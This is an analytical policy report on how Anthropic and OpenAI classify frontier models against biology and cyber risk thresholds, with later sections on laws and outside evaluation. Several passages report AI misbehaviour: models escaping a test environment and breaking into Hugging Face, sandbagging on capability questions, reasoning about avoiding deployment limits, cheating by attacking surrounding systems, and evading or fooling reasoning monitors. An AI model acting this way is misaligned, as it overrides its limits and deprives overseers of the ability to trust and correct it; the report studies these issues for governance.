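If Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, Anthropic would have had to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on the worst threats. It added much of that protection anyway. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers that block advanced biology research, and in the Claude apps its latest Opus model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time) answers those requests instead. It also began a programme to give vetted researchers access to the biological abilities of Mythos 5. These restrictions inconvenienced paying customers, so Anthropic can't have chosen the lower label to avoid them.

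But the higher label might have embarrassed Anthropic. Its Risk Reports must discuss, where relevant, whether its safeguards meet its own recommendations for the whole industry. For CB-2, those recommendations would probably include SL4 security against well-funded thieves. In the June card, Anthropic acknowledged that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of reaching the model's unguarded biological abilities, for instance by stealing its weights. Under the higher label, Anthropic would have had to discuss this as a probable failure to meet its own recommendation. There is no evidence that this influenced the decision, and the policy would not have required a halt.

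According to Anthropic, whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less once the company has safeguards that keep the risk low. That is reasonable on the day of release, when the classifier protects people regardless of the model's risk class. Over time, a finding that the model has crossed the threshold matters because the policy then requires safeguards that would otherwise be voluntary. Without that finding, Anthropic can relax its protections against novel weapons without having to show that they still cover the most likely routes to such a weapon.

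Anthropic soon relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in early testing of Fable 5.2, in November, biology blocks fell by about another 40 per cent compared with Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 blocked about as much as the relaxed version of Fable 5, only about 9 of every 100 biology requests blocked in June would still be blocked in November.

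Better classifiers could block far fewer requests without letting through more dangerous ones. Anthropic wrote in June that it launched with broad classifiers to release Fable sooner and would make them more precise later. It says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1, but outsiders can't easily check that claim, and misuse by trained scientists is a real possibility. In September, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

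A higher label doesn't guarantee that the safeguards are working either. Anthropic had chosen the higher label for weapons risk, and in May 2025 it first deployed models with ASL-3 classifiers, one of its main safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing Anthropic's August Risk Report, that until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms contractors used to rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms.

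### The outside review and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and again concluded that the model did not cross CB-2. Outside reviewers examined the published evidence and agreed that a crossing was unlikely, but they thought the conclusion depended too much on a few people's opinions. By their reading, the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

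The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test did not elicit the model's full ability. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computing and a limit of one million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times as many resources. They wanted Anthropic to raise the limit, show how scores change with more computing, or justify the existing limit. If the model would do much better with more computing, the published score understates its ability. However, even a top score on this test would not show that the model had crossed the threshold.

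The reviewers' most serious objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the weapons evidence for Mythos 5.1, although it had given outsiders a similar version of the model to test for other risks, such as autonomy. They recommended letting a third party see all the unpublished data behind the decision and ask follow-up questions. They also asked for more experts and for new automated tests aimed at the main obstacles to making a weapon. Anthropic does not appear to have answered them publicly. The reviewers' agreement with the label is only modest support for it, because they relied on Anthropic's own account of its tests.

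Outside assessors would find it hard to judge a model's biological ability even with full access. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous biological ability is harder to observe and measure than cyber ability, and that there is little infrastructure for making such judgements deliberately. SecureBio has direct experience of this difficulty because it helped design some of Anthropic's virology tests.

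In November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes results from a new exercise with two problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Sixteen participants worked on each problem. Thirteen on the bacteriophage problem and 14 on the rare earths problem said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

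Other results were more reassuring. No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and this time a team of bacteriophage experts wrote the best one, whereas the generalists had done better in June. The model still overestimated how new its ideas were. The tasks differed, so the 15 days can't be compared with the 72.5 in June, and the two exercises together don't show whether Anthropic's models are getting closer to replacing specialists.

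Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably remains below CB-2, but he wants to know what score would have put it above. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that have kept these models below the threshold, and he is not convinced Anthropic's tests would reveal this in advance.

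## OpenAI's cyber labels from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Critical label could disrupt a company more than any label Anthropic considered for its Claude models, because the Preparedness Framework ties it to a halt in development. In 2026, OpenAI gave its first High label in cybersecurity and, seven months later, its first Critical one. Between the two decisions, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and outside experts asked whether the models had already reached Critical.

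### The first High label in cybersecurity

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule this out, so it labeled the model High as a precaution. A model reaches the threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish on its own.

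OpenAI relied on three tests. The first is a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. The second, CVE-Bench, measures how consistently a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications. The third, Cyber Range, requires the model to break into simulated networks. OpenAI considers good results on all three necessary but not sufficient for the High label, because the tests lack features of real attacks, such as defenders who notice the intruder. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

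The evidence could also have supported the lower label. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the puzzles. Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. The clearest advance was in Cyber Range, where GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

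GPT-5.2-Codex may have deserved the High label too. OpenAI kept it below High because it was not consistent enough. But on CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI associates with consistency, it scored 87 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be due to chance.

The label did not delay a publicly known launch and placed a fairly light burden on customers. Logged-in users had the advanced cyber abilities by default, and only those who used them often had to verify their identity. A monitor checked conversations and could send risky requests to a weaker model. In 1,375 hours of searching, red-teamers found six universal jailbreaks, tricks that work on a whole range of dangerous requests. Britain's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the safeguards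 sufficient, partly because it expected to catch people who used jailbreaks and to fix the gaps quickly.

### "In conjunction with"

Under the framework, OpenAI has four duties when a model has High cyber capability. It must secure the model against theft, protect it against misuse by customers, and contribute to cyber defence, for which it offered 10 million dollars in credits to developers of defensive tools (Fortune, 2026). It must also have safeguards against misalignment when it uses the model internally on a large scale. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

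OpenAI held that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the misalignment safeguards. It wrote in the system card that it had recently realised the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a severe attack, without human direction.

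Those three words do appear in OpenAI's framework, but in the description of the risk, not in the list of required safeguards.

| Part of the framework | What it says | Whose reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | Requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, without mentioning autonomy | The critics' |
| Risk from High cyber capability | A model that can get around OpenAI's controls is dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
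| Entry on long-range autonomy | If a model has High or Critical capabilities in any field, require a report on misalignment safeguards | Unclear: the report may be for every such model or only for autonomous ones |
| Ways to meet the misalignment duty | The company may show that the model cannot act autonomously, for example with tests of long-range autonomy | The critics' |

OpenAI's reading fits the duty's purpose, since a model that can't work alone for long is unlikely to escape or to sabotage much. But the framework already lists showing that a model lacks autonomy as a way to meet the duty, and listing it would have little point if the duty never applied to such models. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI could have met the duty by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy.

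The two readings differ in practice when it is unclear whether the model is autonomous. If the duty applies, OpenAI has to show that the model lacks autonomy or put safeguards in place. On OpenAI's reading, it has to do neither unless it finds that the model is autonomous.

There was plenty of doubt about whether the model could complete a severe attack alone. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". It also reported that the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. Neither observation shows that the model could complete such an attack alone, but both make the possibility harder to dismiss.

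Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models or human practitioners. It also found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its abilities and in some cases reasoned about avoiding limits on its deployment. Apollo warned that the gains it measured might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, such as OpenAI's argument about autonomy. However, Apollo used short tasks and told the model to commit the sabotage, so its results don't show that the model would sabotage research unprompted or escape detection.

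OpenAI therefore used different standards of evidence within one system card. It accepted the High label because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough, but it set aside a duty attached to the label because it had no evidence that the model was autonomous enough. One would expect this pattern if the incentive to under-classify affected the duties instead of the label. An innocent explanation is that OpenAI thought the model was close to the cyber threshold and far from long-range autonomy, but without robust tests it had little basis for being confident about how far.

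OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring could not stop a harmful action. OpenAI said this monitoring would not have been adequate for a report on safeguards against internal risks. If the duty had applied, the company would have had to build better safeguards, limit its internal use of the model, or prove that the model lacked autonomy, which it could not test well.

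In the simple model of a company's decision, the high label costs 50 million dollars and a wrong low label costs 200 million. Suppose that 40 million of the 50 would pay for safeguards on internal use. A company that interprets the label as not requiring those safeguards would pay only 10 million, so it would accept the label at a 5 per cent chance of danger instead of 25 per cent. The lenient interpretation makes the company readier to label the model High, which is good for customers and the public. But the company would then look unusually cautious to anyone who saw only the label, while the internal risk remained unguarded.

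Even under the stricter interpretation, OpenAI would have had a lot of discretion. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misalignment inside the company, but called the High standard "super vague". The standard requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which could describe the safeguards needed at any level of danger.

### The complaint under California law

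The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that OpenAI had released a model with High cyber capability without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. The group added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

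Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and said the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. If OpenAI had amended its plan before the release, the dispute would have been about whether the new rule was wise.

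OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The experts may well have been right about the model, but they work for OpenAI, and the company's leadership appoints the advisory group's members, so their confirmation adds little independent support.

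The California Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. An investigation could lead to fines in the millions of dollars. The complaint shows that outsiders noticed a possible breach, but it does not establish that OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI itself published the note that exposed the problem, although readers first saw its clarification on the day the model came out. Anthropic's timing looks similarly convenient, since it changed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

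When OpenAI (2026) published its separate Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond what the law requires. This could matter in a dispute, since a company might argue that it is legally bound only by the document it wrote for regulators.

### Did the July models reach Critical?

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had labelled High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Several experts thought the models appeared to meet the Critical threshold, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines*.

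A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- With suitable tools, it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system is one that its owner has made difficult to attack.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets from start to finish.

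Johnston thought the July models crossed the threshold on a plain reading, because they had worked independently over a weekend and chained several zero-days together. But he saw room for dispute over "all severity levels". Security specialists rate flaws by how much damage an attacker could do with them. OpenAI might argue that a model has to exploit the most severe kind, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. It was unclear whether the models had exploited a flaw that severe. A single break-in also can't show that a model could do the same to "many" critical systems.

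These objections apply only to the first route. The second doesn't mention severity or require many zero-days, so OpenAI would have needed other grounds for saying that the models didn't meet it. It could hardly have relied on the word "novel", because the framework gives operations that involve new zero-days as an example of novel ones. The models also hadn't received detailed instructions for the attack, since nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

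OpenAI has a better argument based on the word "hardened". In a letter of 4 August on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. The less secure the environment was, the less we can infer about the models' abilities from the escape. The same applies to Hugging Face's defences.

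It is therefore uncertain whether the models met the definition. But the standard OpenAI had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex strongly supported a precautionary Critical label in July, at least for the unreleased model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said if the attack did not reach Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the label. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. A company's failure to answer questions in the first days of an investigation is weak evidence of anything, particularly when it faces possible legal claims.

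On 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed earlier models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", as High and not Critical. This gave the label for one of the two models, but OpenAI did not say whether it had reassessed Sol after the break-in. It did not give the unreleased model's label, and said only that the model was not Astra. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a post about the incident on 26 August. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating Critical, so it had not given the unreleased model that label.

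The models' behaviour also revived the February dispute. They had reportedly operated on their own for days, which Johnston argued was clearly long-range autonomy. If so, even OpenAI's own reading of the framework required misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might reply that the duty applies to "large-scale internal deployment", not to tests. That would mainly show that the duty was too narrow, because a model that escapes from a test can do as much harm as one that escapes from ordinary use.

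In August, OpenAI acknowledged that before it expanded its monitoring that summer, it had mainly monitored internal use and its largest training runs, and had not covered all runs in which models used tools. Right after the incident, it paused research-cluster work in which leading models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI therefore took some of the steps one would expect after a Critical label without saying that the July models warranted that label.

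According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico, the incident fell outside California's rules on disclosure and enforcement. OpenAI had disclosed it voluntarily.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

After a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI decided on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day, before it had finished testing the model. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

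By 1 September OpenAI had firmer evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 severe flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it had not been told about.

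Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that, when someone opened a file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it found several flaws that together let an ordinary user gain full control of the machine.

This is close to the deep access that Johnston had suggested the threshold might require, so OpenAI had better evidence for Astra than anyone had made public about the July models. OpenAI could still have defended a lower label by arguing that one browser and one operating system are not literally "many" critical systems. Instead, it judged the results sufficient and explained the threshold in plain language without the phrase "all severity levels".

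### What the framework demanded

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has set a "Critical standard", which specifies the safeguards and security controls that such a model needs. The framework also states that OpenAI expects to revise it before any model reaches that level.

| What the framework says about Critical | What OpenAI did for Astra |
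|---|---|
| OpenAI expects to revise the framework first | On 18 August, it said it would revise the framework. Its announcements of 1 and 3 September mention no new version |
| Halt further development until a Critical standard is specified | From 7 August, it paused work that did not meet stricter controls and let some other work continue |
| Sufficient safeguards during development | Isolated test environments, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all use of tools |
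| Sufficient safeguards before release | More reliable refusals, monitoring of customers' use of tools, advanced cyber features for selected users only |

By mid-August, some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements and continued, while many tasks remained paused. OpenAI never announced a complete halt, but it held back its largest planned training run, for future versions of Astra, until 28 August.

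Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on when Astra reached Critical under its framework. If it was enough that OpenAI could not rule Critical out, as it had been for High in February, the duty to halt began around 7 August. If the duty began only with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI had by then announced its safeguards and judged them sufficient, so the promise no longer required a halt. The large training run had restarted four days before the designation.

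The framework also lets OpenAI decide how long a halt lasts, because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified a standard, which the company writes itself. OpenAI announced stricter controls on the same day as its first finding about Astra. If those controls counted as a Critical standard, the required halt could have ended almost as soon as it began. OpenAI went beyond that requirement by keeping individual tasks paused until they met the controls.

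It is hard to say how much delay the label caused. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety, and that the company denied the new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Yet OpenAI wrote in September that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its training systems. The 7 August pause is more clearly tied to the label, because it applied to Astra and began with the finding about that model's abilities.

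### Release under the Critical label

OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It gave the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through the Daybreak Blue access programme. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

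OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, giving the models very difficult tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. These results support the decision to release Astra, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors inspect, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes get sabotage past the internal monitors. OpenAI emphasised that it had seen this behaviour mostly when testers asked for it, and that Astra was generally better behaved than Sol. Still, monitoring was one of the main safeguards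 that justified the release, and a model that can hide its abilities makes future labels less reliable.

Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally, and OpenAI monitored its reasoning and actions throughout. In February, the company had argued that its framework did not require misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Seven months later, it had strong safeguards against misalignment for Astra and described misaligned behaviour as one of the two main ways such a model could cause severe harm.

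### A costly label or a convenient one

The strongest evidence of OpenAI's good faith is its announcement of 7 August, which it made before completing its tests, even though its own policy could require a halt. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over cyber concerns. A company determined to avoid the label could have kept testing quietly until the safeguards were ready, then announced the label and the safeguards together.

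The formal label of 1 September is weaker evidence. By then, OpenAI had restarted its large training run, was two days from releasing Astra, and had concluded that its safeguards were sufficient. Most of the delay had already happened, so the final step from "cannot rule out" to "Critical" had few further consequences for OpenAI.

In the simple model, a wrong low label costs 200 million dollars, so a company that cares only about money never accepts a halt costing 500 million. It would accept a four-week partial delay costing 100 million if the chance of danger exceeded 50 per cent. After the Hugging Face incident, regulators and journalists were watching OpenAI closely, and another incident could have been far more damaging. If that raised the cost of a wrong low label to 1 billion dollars, the company would accept the same delay once the chance of danger exceeded 10 per cent. OpenAI's decision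 could therefore reflect self-interest as well as caution, but only because it read the halt as partial and temporary.

Critics could see another commercial advantage for OpenAI in stricter regulation. OpenAI asked California to toughen its AI law that August, and the head of AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune (2026) that large companies like OpenAI might absorb the cost of stronger safeguards more easily than competitors. That gives OpenAI a reason to want its own precautions made compulsory, but it doesn't explain why it would announce an expensive finding about its own model first.

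The label had become less of an obstacle by November. Mehraj reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November and planned to extend access within weeks. A Critical rating is also a selling point for a product meant to find security flaws. OpenAI said the model had found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated as highly severe. It had also helped develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the kernel of Linux, a widely used operating system.

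On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement on its safeguards from training to deployment. By then, it had stopped and resumed training a second time. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in late September after further incidents with its agents, and resumed in October with stronger protections and the models disconnected from the internet. The new incidents, rather than a new label, prompted the September pause. Astra had already carried the Critical label for several weeks when the pause began.

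## Who else could set the threshold, run the test or make the decision

A company that classifies its own model writes the capability threshold, runs the tests and decides the label. A government or an outside organisation could take over any one of these tasks and leave the other two with the company.

Handing each of these tasks to an outsider would fix a different weakness. Outside testers of Claude Opus 4.6 might have written a better survey, but they would still have had no rule for how many worried employees were too many. If a regulator wrote the threshold, a company could no longer reword it as a model approached it, but could still test the model half-heartedly. A regulator that classified a model using the company's own evidence could be misled, as bank supervisors were when they approved biased risk models.

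In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and more than a dozen other organisations asked the Senate to transfer the first two powers, with the government setting binding safety standards and independent auditors examining the models. Few existing arrangements go that far.

| Arrangement | Who writes the threshold | Who runs the tests | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
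| California's SB 53 (in force) | Company | Company | Company |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Company | Company | Company |
| Illinois' SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Company | Company, with a yearly outside audit of compliance | Company |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (enacted) | Company | Company, or a state-approved assessor if the company hires one | Company |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Company | Company, though the European Commission can run its own tests | Company, though the Commission can demand restrictions |
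| White House accord (voluntary) | Company | Company, with an outside auditor of its safety practices | Company |
| Embedded evaluators (voluntary) | Company | Company, alongside outsiders with employee-like access | Company |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Company for labels, Congress for a halt | Company and registered evaluators | Company for labels, a federal judge for a halt |
| American AI Security Act (a bill) | Government | National Security Agency | Release generally depends on the agency's recommendations |

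### What the laws take away from the company

SB 53 covers developers that train very large models and have revenues above 500 million dollars a year. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, a serious crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. The state therefore defines the harm, but the company decides which abilities could cause it and how to test for them. The company must describe its approach to using outside assessors but doesn't have to use any.

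The law prohibits a company from departing from its own framework, which was the basis of the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI. It also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that sincerely convinces itself that the lower label is right would probably be safe if its reasoning was defensible. A company can also amend its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a threshold a week before a release and explain the change three weeks after the release.

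New York's law is similar. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that of the three state laws on frontier models, only Illinois's requires third-party audits. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the new rules, describes these as annual compliance audits starting in 2028.

A compliance audit would have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an outsider, rather than OpenAI, would have judged whether OpenAI's framework required the misalignment safeguards. Such an audit would be much less useful when a company correctly follows a weak rule. An auditor could confirm that Meta had applied its uniqueness test as written, and a Meta model would still lose its critical status whenever a rival released a similar one.

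California made a related choice in SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. By January 2028, a state agency must set the criteria for approving "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. An earlier draft, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), defined an audit as a check on whether a model met minimum safety and security requirements. The enacted text defines it as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The approved organisations must also be competent to assess a model's risks, but the law doesn't require any company to hire one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the announcement from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

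The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Both became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The software industry group BSA called SB 813 premature because California had not decided which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should examine. In its analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Senate Judiciary Committee said that starting with the auditors means the state will already know who is qualified if a later law requires audits. MLex (2026) likewise treats the two laws as a first step towards further rules.

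Early versions of SB 813 would have protected a developer in court if an approved body had certified its model, first as a full defence and later as a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. This would have made certification worth a great deal of money, giving developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier. The final text removed this serious problem. It lets a court consider an audit but does not require the court to treat it as conclusive.

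The European Union lets companies that sign its code of practice define their own risk tiers, but gives its regulator, the European Commission, more power to check them. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. These powers are for investigating compliance or serious risks, not for inspecting every model before release. NPR reports that the Act recommends, but doesn't require, that large developers use outside evaluators.

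### Voluntary promises and bills in Congress

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. A company could keep this promise without asking the auditor to check whether a model's label was correct. Participation under a June executive order is also voluntary. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

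Anthropic went further in mid-September, when it announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was interested in an arrangement like this. An embedded evaluator could learn that the company had dropped a test or reworded a threshold, which an outsider given only the finished model would not see. Embedding might also help with models that recognise when they are being tested. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching, and an embedded evaluator could study records of the models' ordinary work. But the company would still write the threshold and decide how to classify the model.

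In October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess leading developers and their models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which carries Reuters' account of Politico's report. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to report it within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the draft.

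The grounds for suspension are narrow. The danger must be foreseeable and imminent, exceed roughly the same limits on deaths and damage as in SB 53, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Neither Anthropic's precautionary label for Claude Opus 4 nor OpenAI's for GPT-5.3-Codex was based on a finding of imminent catastrophe. A model could therefore deserve a higher label but fall well short of the grounds for suspension, and the company would still decide about such models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy paper behind the draft would cover only the largest developers.

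Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of the details. In June, the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The draft bill would allow only one federal agency, the Commerce Department, to try to halt a model, and the department would have to convince a judge. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would also replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Illinois audits might therefore not survive it. Still, it would require Anthropic to undergo outside evaluation, which no law yet does. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

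The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would have developers write their own frameworks, including the thresholds for catastrophic risk, much as they do under the state laws. In the July version, developers' duties vary with their size and include independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

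Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, is adding audits of work in which AI systems help to build new models. Her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by the end of November. The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own audit duties, but Trahan's outline would let stricter state laws stand, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

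Other proposals focus on the decision. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. However, the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured tests, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would still make the first judgement, but they would have to defend it to someone with legal authority.

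Only the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would largely move all three powers from developers to the government. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber and weapons abilities, and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without them if the government missed its deadline. An overworked agency might therefore let a dangerous model through without judging it safe. Because the bill concerns release, it wouldn't settle how a company labels a model it uses only internally.

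### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

For now, most outside evaluation happens on terms the company offers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can nearly dictate what evaluators accept.

Time is the clearest example. SecureBio agreed to test GPT-6 Astra's biological abilities in five working days, which already limited the scope of the assessment, but it received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

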